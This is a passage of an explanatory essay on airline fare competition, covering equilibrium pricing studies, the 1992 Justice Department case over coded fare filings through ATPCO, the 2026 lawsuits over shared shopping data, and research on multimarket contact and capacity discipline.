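Competition had the opposite effect in Netessine and Shumsky's game, where airlines sold too few cheap seats. With fares fixed, an airline can't attract early customers by undercutting its rival, so it can gain extra revenue only from late customers whom the rival turns away. An airline with a traditional fare ladder is somewhere between the two models, because it can lower its cheapest available fare by reopening a class but can't charge any price it likes.

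### Estimates from 58 routes

The best evidence from real markets is in *Dynamic Price Competition*, whose results have changed between versions. The drafts of July and August 2022 use daily prices and bookings for US routes with two competing airlines. Hortaçsu, Öry and Williams estimated demand on 58 of these routes, then calculated what the airlines would charge in a full equilibrium. For some routes and departure dates, this required solving for more than 131 million combinations of time and remaining seats.

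Under uniform pricing, each airline sets one price for a flight and keeps it until departure. In the August 2022 draft, this raised estimated welfare by 2.2 per cent relative to the equilibrium but cut the number of tickets sold by 6.4 per cent. Airlines earned less and travellers as a group gained. When prices could change, travellers who book early and care most about price did better because they paid less, while late customers did worse because few seats were left by then and an airline could raise its price once its rival was running out.

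Studies of single sellers, including an earlier study by Williams of routes with only one airline, had found that changing prices over time raises welfare. A lone airline that sells a seat early bears the whole loss of future revenue. With two airlines, part of that loss falls on neither of them, and the airline that doesn't sell the seat usually gains.

The 2022 drafts also tested two heuristics based on industry practice. Airlines using them choose among preset fares and consider which fares the rival might charge, but don't learn anything new about demand or the rival's strategy as departure approaches. The July 2022 draft of *Dynamic Price Competition* reports that these heuristics had an ambiguous effect on revenue but led to higher welfare than the full equilibrium, which had the lowest of all the alternatives tested.

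A later revision of *Dynamic Price Competition*, with Betancourt as a fourth author, is more favourable to heuristics, finding that they raise revenue by 4 to 5 per cent and consumer surplus by 3 per cent compared with the full equilibrium. It was still the current version on the National Bureau of Economic Research's website at the start of December 2026. The revision's abstract no longer mentions uniform pricing, so the 2.2 and 6.4 per cent figures are best treated as results of the 2022 drafts only.

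### How much depends on the assumptions

These percentages all compare one simulated market with another. The demand estimates come from real bookings, but nobody has observed two airlines playing the full equilibrium. To play it, each airline would have to know its rival's remaining seats and the demand for both flights, and solve a problem with millions of possible states. The percentages therefore don't show that airlines' current systems outperform a strategic system that an airline could realistically build.

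The results also depend on how demand changes over time. Betancourt and colleagues ran two simulations with one seat per airline. When customers' sensitivity to price stayed constant, equilibrium prices were always higher than efficient. When late customers were less sensitive than early ones, prices were too low early on and too high near departure. The 2022 drafts find that demand follows the second pattern. A 1 per cent price rise cuts a flight's sales by about 1.4 per cent on average, and generally by less as departure approaches. As before, the estimates are least reliable at prices that late customers rarely saw.

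As in the study of one airline's departments, the economists had to scale up a single airline's search data. The August 2022 draft reports that the results hold under different scaling factors, and when hidden influences on demand are allowed to affect prices too. These checks don't test the assumption that a customer who doesn't buy immediately never returns. Betancourt and colleagues defend that assumption with two years of website data from a large US airline, in which few customers seemed to delay their purchases. But the equilibrium includes price cuts, which could give customers a reason to wait if airlines really priced that way.

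The choice of heuristic probably matters at least as much. The effect on revenue was ambiguous in the 2022 drafts but a clear gain in the revision, so it evidently depends on details of the model or the pricing rules. The rules come from one large airline's internal practice, and the 2022 drafts assume that both competitors follow the same rule. The result could differ if a rival used different software or had analysts who often overrode it. In 2024, Betancourt and colleagues left measuring how often the scarcity trap occurs in real data for future research, so it isn't clear how much of the 4 to 5 per cent gain comes from escaping it.

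Even if the gain is real, the airlines may not be able to keep it. As in the earlier example of two airlines stuck at $300, each has a reason to install a more strategic system, even though both would earn less if both did.

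## How did airlines use a shared fare database to coordinate prices?

Airlines that would all earn more at higher fares could agree not to undercut each other, but US law forbids such agreements. In December 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and ATPCO, alleging that the airlines had made such agreements through the fare database. The eight were American, United, Delta, Northwest, USAir, Continental, TWA and Alaska, all part-owners of ATPCO. The suit followed a three-year investigation, according to the department's *Justice Department Files Price Fixing Suit Against Eight Airlines* (1992). The case never went to trial and no airline admitted wrongdoing, so almost all the detail about what happened comes from the government, which based parts of its account on the airlines' own documents.

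### How a fare filing could carry a message

Each airline sent its fare changes to ATPCO at least once every working day. An airline could attach up to two footnotes to any fare, each with a short code such as "A" or "32". The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) explained how the airlines had allegedly used these features to negotiate with each other.

| Feature of a filing | Ordinary meaning | Alleged use between airlines |
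|---|---|---|
| First ticket date | The first day customers can buy the fare | To propose an increase before selling at that price |
| Last ticket date | The last day customers can buy the fare | To propose ending a discount |
| Footnote code | A label for the footnote that holds the dates | To link fares in different markets as parts of one offer |

The airline could change the dates or withdraw the fare, so it could show its rivals a fare that it might never sell.

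This let airlines propose fare increases at almost no cost. In the earlier example of two airlines that can charge $200 or $300, an airline that raises its fare alone loses half its revenue until the other follows. If it files the $300 fare with a first ticket date two weeks away, it keeps selling at $200 and loses nothing while it waits to see whether the other airline will match the increase.

The Department described a typical increase. One airline filed higher fares in a group of markets, to go on sale in two weeks, and put a last ticket date on the fares these would replace. A rival could agree by filing the same increases with the same date, or propose a change by filing different fares or adding or removing markets. The airlines could also trade, with one accepting an unwanted increase in two markets if the other did the same in two more. If they had not agreed by the time the date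 approached, they postponed it and kept negotiating. Once every significant competitor had filed the same fares with the same date, they all raised their fares on that day.

When an airline wanted a smaller increase or none, the others filed low fares in markets that mattered to it and offered to remove them once it agreed. When it wanted to raise fares in fewer markets, the others refused to raise any. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), a notice about the later settlement, quotes a Continental employee who explained that with ticket dates, an increase could be "delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers.

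Airlines allegedly used last ticket dates to remove discounts in much the same way. An airline that wanted a discount to end put a last ticket date on its own version of the fare and waited to see whether its rivals did the same. If one rival had introduced the discount, the airline could file a low fare, due to expire in a few days, on one of that rival's profitable routes. To make the connection obvious, it could give the new fare the same dollar amount as the rival's discount and a footnote code that it used for nothing else. The Department interpreted such a filing as an offer to remove one discount in exchange for the other.

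### Why public fares were not enough

The Department argued that competitors can keep prices above the competitive level only if they find terms they can all accept, notice when somebody departs from them, and make departing unprofitable. This was easier for airlines because many routes had only a few competitors and everyone could see current fares. An airline could also check in the reservation systems whether a rival still had discount seats open, so it would probably notice if the rival kept its fares in line but quietly sold more discount seats.

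The size of the networks made coordination harder, since each airline sold tickets between thousands of pairs of cities and constantly changed its fares. Airlines also preferred different fares on the same route, especially where one flew nonstop from its own hub and the other sent its passengers through another city. And because a fare cut meant to punish a rival looks like any other fare cut, a third airline might misread it, cut its own fares and start an unwanted price war.

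Airlines used footnote codes to show which fares belonged to the same offer, so an airline could accept higher fares at a rival's hub in return for higher fares at its own. They also used the codes to mark a fare cut as retaliation and show what had provoked it.

Airlines or their contractors ran programs that sorted ATPCO's data into detailed daily reports, where staff could see proposed changes in every market and pick out the ones that shared a footnote code. Travel agents' reservation systems displayed one market at a time and left out the codes. This difference is among the better evidence that the airlines meant the codes for each other, since customers could not see them.

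People, not software, chose the messages. In the government's account, the airlines negotiated, and the employees it quotes interpreted filings and understood what ticket dates were for. Revenue management systems had no direct part in the exchange. ATPCO received no information about seat allocations, so the airlines bargained over which fares to list, not how many seats to sell at each. The database and sorting programs made it practical for people to bargain over hundreds of markets at once.

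### Dallas, Chicago and Atlanta, April 1989

In the Department's main example, American offered discounts in April 1989 on a few flights each day between its hubs in Dallas and Chicago. Delta saw the fares and offered the same discounts on all its flights between the two cities, because demand for them all was low.

American responded with three filings. It matched Delta by extending the discounts to all its own Dallas–Chicago flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It also refiled the original discounts, limited to two flights, with a first ticket date in the future. And it filed discounts between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same dollar amounts, footnote code and last ticket date as its Dallas–Chicago fares.

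The Department read the three filings as one offer from American to Delta. In its view, American used the short last ticket date to signal that it did not want discounts on every flight, and the future fares to show what it wanted instead. The Atlanta fares showed what Delta would face if it refused, and American used the matching code and amounts to let Delta know why it had filed them.

A Delta pricing employee noticed the matching amounts and footnotes and called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its Dallas–Chicago discounts and filed new ones limited to two flights. American then removed its Atlanta discounts before their last ticket date. The price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers.

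This is strong evidence that American was sending a message and that Delta understood it. The employee's note records that interpretation, and American's early withdrawal suggests that the last ticket date was never meant for customers. It is less clear that the two airlines made an agreement. Delta may have decided on its own that cheap seats to Chicago were not worth a fare war in Atlanta. The Department argued that Delta did exactly what American had proposed and that American then kept its side of the bargain, but no court ruled on whether there was an agreement.

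### How much did travellers pay?

The government said it had identified more than 50 agreements between April 1988 and May 1990. These agreements raised fares in hundreds of city pairs, including busy business routes such as New York–Chicago and small leisure markets such as Klamath Falls, Oregon, to Tampa, Florida. Reported cost totals differ enormously, mainly because they measure different things.

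The smallest estimate is $11 million, which the economist Jonathan Baker calculated for the government as the cost to travellers of a single agreement. The figure covers only 29 of the 400 markets the agreement affected, and the Department presented it as a minimum.

The largest estimate is that the scheme inflated ticket prices by up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992, a figure the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* attributed to investigators. That period is longer than the one for which the government identified specific agreements, so the total may include higher fares that no particular agreement explains. The Department put annual sales in the domestic industry at $40 billion, so $1.9 billion would be about 1 per cent of what travellers spent over those years.

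Baker's estimate cannot be scaled up to check the newspaper's total. It works out at about $380,000 per market. If the cost had been the same in all 400 markets, that one agreement would have cost about $150 million, and 50 agreements of the same size would have cost more than $7 billion, roughly four times the newspaper's total. Probably either the 29 markets in Baker's estimate were bigger than most markets, or the agreement was bigger than most agreements.

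The Los Angeles Times also reported that the airlines had settled a separate class action and planned to issue nearly $500 million in ticket vouchers under the settlement. Lawyers negotiated that amount, so it is not an estimate of the harm, and a voucher is worth its face value only to someone who flies again.

### The airlines' defence

American "vigorously denied" the allegations and maintained its pricing practices were legal. It said it settled to avoid the burden and expense of litigation and because the Department had clarified what the settlement would allow.

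Defenders of ticket dates argued that a traveller who knows a fare will rise next Tuesday can buy on Monday, which seemed reasonable on the face of it. More than 700 people and organisations commented on the first settlement, which was with United and USAir, and the great majority opposed it. Travel agents, consumer groups and a committee of the House of Representatives argued that fares would become less predictable without the dates.

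The government replied that the dates were too unreliable to help anyone, calculating that they were wrong 54 per cent of the time. In 28 per cent of cases a fare was still on sale 15 days or more after its last ticket date, and in 13 per cent the airline withdrew it early. The airlines also had no consistent policy on how much notice to give. This weakens the claim that ticket dates existed for customers' benefit, although a date that is right nearly half the time still has some value to somebody planning a trip.

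Advance filing also had an innocent origin. When the government regulated fares, airlines had to file changes ahead of time for officials to review. The Department gave this history as one reason for bringing a civil case in a second notice headed *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (June 1994). In a criminal trial, it would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the airlines intended to fix prices, and the airlines could have replied that regulators had once required the system they were using. In a civil case, it needed to show only that a violation was more likely than not. The Department was confident that it could "easily" have met this standard, though it never had to do so in court.

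The suit had two counts. The first alleged price-fixing, which is illegal in itself under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. The second alleged that the airlines had agreed to run ATPCO in a way that made coordination unreasonably easy. This count did not require proof that they had agreed on any particular fare, and a court would have judged it by weighing the arrangement's effects on competition. The Department conceded that the structure of the industry made some coordination inevitable, but argued that the database produced more of it. If that is right, the same features of the database supported both explicit and tacit collusion, and the second count was a way to attack both.

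In *United States v. Airline Tariff Pub. Co.* (1993), Judge Stanley Harris approved the first settlement without deciding whether the airlines had broken the law, because his task was only to determine whether the remedy served the public interest. He saw some merit in both sides' predictions about consumers and deferred to the government. Several airlines had already followed most of the terms for about nine months with little sign of harm, which supported approval. The Department received one letter when it invited comments on the second settlement, which covered the other six airlines and ATPCO.

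### What the settlement banned and what it allowed

The first settlement took effect in November 1993 and the second in August 1994. They were almost identical and targeted the features that had let airlines discuss fares without selling them. The table lists the main rules of the 1994 version, including how the Department said it would apply them.

| Practice | Status under the 1994 settlement |
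|---|---|
| Filing a fare that goes on sale at a later date | Banned |
| Filing a last ticket date | Banned, unless the airline advertises it to the public or is matching another airline's sale |
| Using duplicate or empty footnotes, or fare codes that contain messages | Banned |
| Filing a higher fare beside an identical lower one to see who matches it | Banned |
| Raising fares on Friday and withdrawing the increase on Sunday if rivals don't match | Allowed |
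| Answering a rival's discount with low fares on one of its important routes | Allowed, if customers can really buy them |
| Taking rivals' public fares into account | Allowed |
| Selling tickets now for travel months later | Allowed |

The settlement also barred ATPCO from sending fare changes to airlines before it sent them to the reservation systems, or more often than those systems updated. This prevented airlines from exchanging filings that the public had no chance to see. Each company had to appoint an antitrust compliance officer, and staff involved in pricing had to certify every year that they understood the rules.

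The two items about weekend increases and retaliation come from a letter that American's lawyer, Michael Doyle, sent to the Department in January 1994. He asked whether the settlement would also prohibit several practices he described as "functionally similar to the use of ticketing dates". Roger Fones, the official in charge, confirmed that it would not, and added that the Department had no present intention of challenging the practices under the antitrust laws. All the remaining defendants relied on these answers when they agreed to settle.

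One of Doyle's examples looks very much like a negotiation. On a Friday, airline A raises its fares on certain routes by 10 per cent. On Saturday, airline B raises its fares on the same routes by 5 per cent. On Sunday, A withdraws its increase and B does the same. The next Friday, A raises its fares by 5 per cent, B matches on Saturday, and both keep the new fares. The Department allowed this exchange, in which A made a proposal, B made a counterproposal and A accepted it.

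The difference is that customers could buy these fares. An airline that raised its fares on a Friday could lose sales to cheaper rivals for at least 24 hours, so proposing an increase was no longer risk-free. But the loss may have been small. Tom Parsons, who edited the magazine *Best Fares*, told the Los Angeles Times that airlines were already raising fares on weekends because business was very slow then, and that the settlement would work only if it banned weekend increases.

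Another of Doyle's examples is close to the Dallas dispute. Airline A offers a $101 fare on a route that matters to airline B. B matches it and also offers $101 on a route that matters to A. After a day B withdraws both fares, and A withdraws its own the next day. Under the settlement, American could still have cut fares to Atlanta in response to Delta's discounts to Chicago. But it could not have used an expiry date and a shared code to show that the cuts were a response, or filed the fares it wanted Delta to adopt before putting them on sale. Delta would have had to infer the connection from the fares and their timing, which is easier for airlines that have read each other's filings for years.

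### Did fares fall?

In a 2010 study, *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, the economist Amalia Miller found that prices fell during the government's investigation and rose after the settlement.

American, United and USAir had followed most of the new rules since early 1993, and so had Southwest and America West, which the government had not sued. By the time the last six airlines settled in March 1994, all of them had been complying for more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times. The later rise in prices therefore did not come from a return to the old ticket dates.

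One explanation is that the airlines became cautious while the government was examining their filings, then grew more confident once they knew exactly what was legal. They had written confirmation that weekend increases and retaliation across markets were acceptable, and these could partly replace the banned codes. The findings fit this explanation well but don't establish it, because the early 1990s also brought a recession and several airline bankruptcies, and both fares and demand were likely to change as the industry recovered. The study does suggest that banning one channel of communication was not enough to bring fares down for good.

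### American's return to court

ATPCO's footnotes also held travel dates, which govern when a customer can fly, as well as ticket dates, which govern when a customer can buy a fare. The settlement allowed travel dates because customers need them, but the Department warned in 1994 that airlines must not start using them to coordinate fare changes.

The Department of Justice later accused American Airlines, in effect, of using a future travel date for the same purpose as a future ticket date. According to *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004), American published a fare that customers had to buy further in advance than before, but applied the stricter rule only to travel after a future date. Passengers flying sooner were unaffected, so American ran much less risk of losing them to airlines with looser rules. Its rivals could still see the change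 and decide whether to follow.

On 6 August 2004, four days before the ten-year settlement was due to expire, the Department of Justice asked a court to find American in contempt. American agreed the same day to pay $3 million and to stop using travel dates when it started or matched fare increases. The airline called the matter a "technical dispute" about its 2002 change to the purchase requirements on selected fares, and said it had settled without admitting wrongdoing, in a statement carried in Breaking Travel News' *American Settles Consent Decree Dispute*. The court approved the department's *Settlement Agreement and Order* (2004) that September, again without a trial.

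### The lawsuits of November 2026

ATPCO now faces new allegations about a different kind of information. Two groups of ticket buyers have sued ATPCO, several airlines and 3Victors, a data company that ATPCO bought in December 2023. *Airlines Sued Over Shared Fare Data Through ATPCO* (Levine, 2026) summarises both complaints. *Brown v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company*, filed in Virginia on 3 November 2026, names American, Delta, Southwest, Alaska and JetBlue. *Ward v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company*, filed in Seattle the next day, also names United and Hawaiian. Both groups seek triple damages and an order to end the alleged exchange of information. When Levine wrote on 7 November, the defendants had not answered either complaint and no judge had ruled on the claims.

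The plaintiffs allege that airlines have begun to pool shopping data, the records of what travellers search for and what each airline offers them in reply. The data include prices that an airline generates for a single search and never publishes. The plaintiffs don't object to airlines reading each other's published fares.

Brown alleges that the arrangement began no later than 25 July 2023. The complaints say that ATPCO announced a "clean room" that month, a shared computing service in which airlines could analyse their combined shopping data. They also describe three 3Victors products. They say Iris collects shopping data directly from airlines' systems, on terms that 3Victors summarised as "the more you contribute, the more you receive". They say PriceEye shows an airline where its fares differ from its rivals' and ranks the differences by their effect on revenue. DemandView, launched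 on 5 October 2026, allegedly shows where searches are increasing before they turn into bookings.

If the description is accurate, an airline would learn much more from shopping data than from searching for a rival's fares one trip at a time, including how many people searched for each trip and what prices they received. It could also see, across the rival's whole network, when cheaper fares stopped appearing, although it would not see the rival's booking limits directly.

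The Ward complaint alleges that PriceEye alerts airlines to a lower fare within hours, according to *United and Southwest among airlines facing class action over alleged fare sharing* (Richards, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that these alerts remove the incentive to cut fares, because rivals can match a cut before it pays off.

The same data could also make airlines compete harder. Searches that did not lead to a booking would help an airline estimate the demand it turned away. In the earlier model of two airlines stuck at $300, an airline that took its rival's fare into account would have cut its own. Which effect is larger depends on what data the airlines received and how they used it, and a description of the products is not enough to establish either.

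The publicly described evidence also varies by defendant. Hagens Berman's *Airline Pricing Information-Exchange* (2026), a page from the law firm that brought Ward, identifies American, Alaska and JetBlue as 3Victors customers and notes that a Southwest pricing manager spoke at ATPCO's 2026 conference. It describes Delta and United mainly through their seats on ATPCO's board. This difference may matter because, according to Richards, two of Ward's four claims concern the airlines that govern ATPCO and set up the exchange, and the other two concern airlines that used it to share data.

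Hagens Berman also says that about 80 per cent of US domestic passengers fly with airlines that sit on ATPCO's board or use its competitive pricing tools. That figure indicates how far the alleged exchange might reach, but because it combines the two groups, it doesn't show how much of the market shares data. The firm adds that ATPCO's own research found that airlines earn more when they price the same way. This would give airlines a motive to coordinate, but wouldn't show that they had done so.

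The plaintiffs have offered two figures for the effect on fares. Brown cites an analysis of government statistics in which the average one-way fare on 693 US routes rose by 30.7 per cent, from $198.71 in early 2022 to $259.66 in early 2026. That increase reflects all causes, including general inflation and the recovery from the pandemic, and it is measured from more than a year before the date on which Brown says the exchange had begun. MyNorthwest's *‘We’re estimating between 10 and 20%’* (2026) reports an estimate by a Seattle attorney suing the airlines that passengers may be paying 10 to 20 per cent more than they should.

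The two figures imply that the average fare in early 2026 would have been between $216 and $236 without the alleged exchange, still 9 to 19 per cent higher than in 2022. So even if the attorney is right, other causes account for a substantial part of the increase.

Ward cites airline executives' remarks about fares in 2026, the first year in which the exchange allegedly operated with all its features. Richards reports that the complaint quotes Delta's chief executive on a 20 per cent price increase that met limited resistance from travellers, and United's chief executive on fares that did not fall when fuel prices did. Both remarks are consistent with weak competition, but executives might also say the same when flights are full and demand is strong. DemandView launched only a month before the suits, so it can have had little effect on these fares.

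The old settlement no longer restricts ATPCO. Levine says both complaints date the end of its restrictions to 2003 and 2004, which fits the ten-year term of the 1994 judgment. Richards gives 2011 for the last of them, possibly because of the separate order against American. Even if the restrictions still applied, they might not cover the conduct the plaintiffs describe, because the 1994 rules dealt mainly with announcements of future fares, while the new suits concern private records of current offers and searches. The closest precedent is the second count of the 1992 case, which accused the airlines of building a system that made coordination too easy, but no court ever ruled on it.

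The plaintiffs' published figures don't include the comparison needed to show that the exchange raised fares. If the exchange did raise them, fares should have risen more on routes where several participating airlines compete than on similar routes where those airlines face rivals outside the exchange, and the gap should have opened when the airlines began to contribute data. The companies' own records would include when each airline joined and what it could see afterwards.

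## Do airlines keep fares high without exchanging messages?

If an airline cuts a fare on one route, a rival that also flies several hundred of the airline's other routes can retaliate on whichever of them would hurt the airline most. Economists call this overlap multimarket contact. An airline that leaves its rivals' important routes alone because it fears retaliation doesn't need to propose or agree to anything, so its restraint is a form of tacit collusion that a ban on coded fare filings doesn't prevent.

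### Why meeting on many routes might matter

In the best-known example, Steven Elkins, a senior director at Northwest Airlines, testified that Northwest had lowered fares on night flights to the West Coast that were leaving with empty seats. Continental quickly cut its prices in markets important to Northwest. Elkins wrote in a memo to the airline's pricing analysts, "We Will Live by the Golden Rule!" He explained that he did not want an analyst to start anything in another carrier's market "for fear of what that other carrier might do to retaliate". The Wall Street Journal reported the testimony in October 1990, and Evans and Kessides (1994) quote it in *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, which takes its title from the memo.

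Seats on the night flights were going to waste, so a revenue management system that optimized only those flights would have favoured the cheap fares. A manager held back because of concerns about other routes.

Competing on more routes doesn't always make it easier for airlines to collude. In the earlier example of two airlines that both charge $300, an airline that cuts its fare to $200 gains $4,000 in the first week, then loses $6,000 a week once its rival matches the cut. If the two airlines compete on ten identical routes, it can cut all ten fares at once, gaining $40,000 in the first week and then losing $60,000 a week. The gain and the loss are both ten times larger, so the airline has no more reason to keep its fares high than it had on one route.

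Sharing more than one route does help airlines keep fares high when the routes differ, as the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston argued in 1990. Suppose the airlines share two routes, and a low-cost carrier is about to enter one of them and force the fare down to $200 whatever they do. On that route, neither airline would lose anything by cutting its fare now and collecting the $4,000. But if its rival would respond on the other route too, the cut would cost it $6,000 a week there. An airline that cut both fares at once would gain $8,000 in the first week but be worse off by the end of the third.

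The threat is weak against an airline that shares few routes with its rivals. In a master's thesis, *Airline Fare Competition*, Barth (1990) tested this with US fares from the second quarter of 1986. Fares were higher on routes dominated by airlines that served many markets than on routes where smaller airlines carried about 10 per cent of the traffic or more. However, fares on monopoly routes were no higher than on more competitive ones, which Barth found hard to explain. His model may have missed something important about what determines fares.

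### Estimates from fares

Evans and Kessides studied the 1,000 largest US domestic routes between 1984 and 1988. They measured contact on each route by counting the routes that each pair of airlines flying it had in common, then averaging the counts. Fares were about 5 per cent higher on a route at the 75th percentile of contact than on one at the 25th, where the average was 128 shared routes lower.

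In the 2012 version of *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, Ciliberto and Williams repeated the exercise with data on 17 airlines from 2006 to 2008, then extended it to 6,366 routes. Their results depend heavily on the sample and the method.

| Routes included | Method | Effect on fares of 128 more shared routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 largest | Changes over time on each route | 3 to 4% higher |
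| All | Changes over time on each route | Very slightly lower |
| All except monopolies | Changes over time on each route | Less than 1% higher |
| All | Airport gates | About 6.5% higher |
| All except monopolies | Airport gates | About 8.5% higher |

The slight fall in the second row is misleading, because a monopoly route has no contact by definition but often has high fares. The last two rows address a different problem. Airlines choose which routes to fly, and whatever attracts them to a route may also affect its fares. Ciliberto and Williams therefore predicted contact from the share of gates each airline leased at the route's two airports. Many of these leases run for more than 20 years, so a recent change in demand can't have caused those leases.

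But an airline with many gates at an airport usually has a hub there, and hubs raise fares for other reasons, such as more destinations and better frequent-flyer benefits. In the same regressions, fares were around 20 per cent higher when one end of the route was the airline's own hub. Ciliberto and Williams controlled for hubs and for the size of each airline's network. If those controls miss even a small part of a hub's advantage, the gate method's estimate of the effect of contact could include it. The two highest estimates in the table therefore require a stronger assumption than the others.

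Ciliberto and Williams also looked for two pricing patterns that theory associates with collusion. Colluding airlines should charge more similar prices, because each considers the sales it takes from the other. They may also keep prices steadier, so that neither mistakes an ordinary change for cheating. Ciliberto and Williams found both patterns. When a pair of airlines had 10 per cent more routes in common, the gap between their fares was about 1 per cent smaller, and their average fare varied about 1 per cent less over time. Both effects are small, and airlines with similar networks probably have similar costs and customers too. Airlines also routinely match each other's lowest fares, which narrows the gap whether or not they are colluding.

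### How much weight does an airline give its rival?

Ciliberto and Williams next estimated how far each airline took its rivals' profits into account. Their model gives each pair of airlines a weight between 0 and 1. At 0, an airline considers only its own profit. At 1, it sets fares as if it owned the rival too. The condition for an airline's best price is

own sales + (effect of own price on own sales × own margin) + weight × (effect of own price on rival's sales × rival's margin) = 0

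where the margin is the fare minus the cost of carrying one more passenger. The first two terms describe ordinary competition. The third makes a high fare more attractive, because some of the customers it drives away go to the rival.

In the earlier example where two airlines with spare seats would charge $200 under competition and $300 as a single owner, this condition gives

price = 600 / (3 − weight)

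The table applies this formula to the weights that Ciliberto and Williams estimated for real pairs of airlines. The last column shows what the invented airlines would charge, not actual fares.

| Airlines, early 2007 | Routes in common | Estimated weight | Price in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska and Delta | 35 | 0.05 | $203 |
| American and JetBlue | 84 | 0.06 | $204 |
| AirTran and Delta | 455 | 0.37 | $228 |
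| American and Delta | 855 | 0.86 | $280 |
| Delta and US Airways | 1,150 | 0.97 | $296 |

By this measure, the largest airlines were cooperating almost perfectly, and more contact between them would hardly have raised fares. Ciliberto and Williams concluded that mergers between such airlines should have little effect on their market power.

That conclusion needs much better evidence than the model can provide, because nobody outside the airlines observes the cost of carrying one more passenger. The model's estimate of the median cost is $106 if it assumes full competition, $61 if it assumes full collusion, and $75 with the estimated weights, so high fares can indicate either high costs or cooperation. The model separates the two by assuming that cooperation depends only on contact, and in the same way for every pair of airlines. It may therefore count other differences between pairs as cooperation.

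Pricing software that ignores competitors could produce the same result. The formula above also applies to two airlines that each estimate demand from their own records, with the correlation between their past fares in place of the weight. With a correlation of 0.86, those airlines would also settle at $280. An economist who knew their demand and costs would estimate a weight of 0.86, even though neither airline considered the other's revenue. Airlines that meet on many routes might well have more closely correlated fares, since they file similar fare ladders, but none of these studies tested that.

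### What airlines told their investors

Airlines also talk in public. For years, US airline executives used quarterly earnings calls with analysts and reporters to praise "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in adding seats. On 1 July 2015 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Justice was investigating whether American, Delta, Southwest and United had colluded to limit seats. Ticket buyers sued the same four airlines, and American and Southwest had settled by 2021.

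Executives' remarks on earnings calls fall between silence and agreement. In 1982 Robert Crandall, then running American, made an explicit proposal to one competitor when he telephoned the head of Braniff and offered to raise American's fares by 20 per cent if Braniff followed. By contrast, an executive who recommends discipline on an earnings call is legitimately addressing investors, makes no commitment and names no route. But competitors can listen too, and some remarks come close to a conditional offer. In 2008 Alaska's management called for a proportionate reduction "across all carriers in any given market", announced some cuts of its own, and said it could reverse them if competitors did not respond.

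In *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021) tested whether airlines cut seats after their executives talked publicly about limiting capacity. They collected 520 transcripts of earnings calls from 11 airlines, covering late 2002 to 2016, and removed everything the analysts and operators said. They counted any transcript in which an executive used the phrase "capacity discipline". To catch other wordings, they used software to find transcripts that mentioned capacity together with demand or GDP. All three economists read the 248 it found and counted the 105 they agreed were relevant. These included ambiguous remarks, such as a promise to match capacity to expected demand.

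The idea appeared in 41 per cent of calls by legacy airlines, the older network carriers such as American, Delta and United, but in only 7 per cent of Southwest's. The economists therefore focused on routes with at least two legacy airlines, and examined how the number of seats offered each month changed after all the legacy airlines on a route had discussed discipline in their latest calls.

Each airline offered 2.0 per cent fewer seats on those routes, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 3.2 per cent. The comparison allows for each airline's usual capacity on the route and its overall capacity in that quarter. For example, if Delta and United both talk about discipline and Alaska does not, the method tests whether Delta cut more seats on routes it shares with United than on routes it shares with Alaska. A general fall in demand or a rise in fuel prices would affect both kinds of route,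 so neither can easily explain the difference.

The most obvious innocent explanation is that airlines were telling investors about cuts they would have made anyway. If so, an airline should also offer fewer seats when it is the only one talking about cuts.

| Who discussed capacity discipline | Seats offered afterwards |
|---|---|
| Every legacy airline on the route | 2.0% fewer |
| Only one of them | 1.7% more by that airline |
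| All but one of them | No clear change |
| All the airline's legacy rivals, but not the airline itself | No clear change by that airline |
| An airline with no competitor on the route | No fall |

These results count strongly against that explanation. Aryal and colleagues also considered whether the airlines were sharing honest information about weak demand, without coordinating. They argue that in that case a silent airline would have cut seats after hearing bad news from its rivals, and it didn't. This argument is less conclusive, because an airline may stay silent when its own prospects are good, which could offset the bad news.

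Several other findings weaken the case for coordination. Low-cost carriers rarely talked about discipline, yet on routes they shared with legacy airlines they cut seats by 3.4 per cent, compared with the legacy airlines' 2.0 per cent. They may have been following the larger airlines, but the routes may also have shared some feature that the study did not measure. When Aryal and colleagues defined routes by city instead of airport, the effect disappeared. It returned, at 1.9 per cent, when they excluded New York and Washington, which have three airports each. They also found a small but statistically significant link between seats and talk that had not yet taken place. Such a result normally suggests that the model has left something out, though they describe it as reassuring.

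The pattern also ended after the press reported the investigation in July 2015. From then on, airlines offered about 6 per cent more seats when they all talked about discipline. Airlines may have become more careful while the government was watching, as they perhaps had during the investigation of ATPCO. But the data cover only about a year after the press reports.

Average fares rose by about 0.6 per cent when all the legacy airlines talked, with a margin of error that includes zero. A rise of that size could occur without anyone changing a fare. In the earlier example, an airline with 100 seats protects 42 for $300 customers and sells the other 58 at $120. If managers cut the flight to 98 seats, Littlewood's rule still protects 42, so both lost seats come out of the cheap class. The average fare paid then rises by about 0.8 per cent, even though the software that applies the rule has no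 information about competitors.

### Why parallel fares prove little

Airlines' fares can move together for many reasons. All airlines pay roughly the same price for fuel, and a recession reduces demand for all of them at once. Barth points out that fares could rise and fall almost in step even if each airline responded to these changes independently. An airline may also follow a competitor's increase because it believes the competitor knows more about demand. A failed increase can look like a negotiation even if nobody is negotiating. In May 1989, Continental dropped a planned rise in summer fares after competitors refused to match it, but any airline would do the same if it expected to lose customers by charging more than its rivals.

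The best of these studies account for common shocks by comparing routes within the same period. They have more difficulty accounting for anything that affects the same pairs of airlines on the same routes, such as neighbouring hubs or similar customers. They also cannot show that the airlines exchanged no messages. The data from 1984 to 1988 overlap slightly with the period when the government said airlines were negotiating through ATPCO, and fares from 2006 to 2008 would look the same whether or not the airlines had communicated privately.

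The large airlines probably show some mutual restraint in competing with each other. Most of the fare studies, which span two decades, support this, and Northwest's memo shows that at least one airline did it deliberately. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the estimates of almost perfect cooperation are the least reliable evidence.

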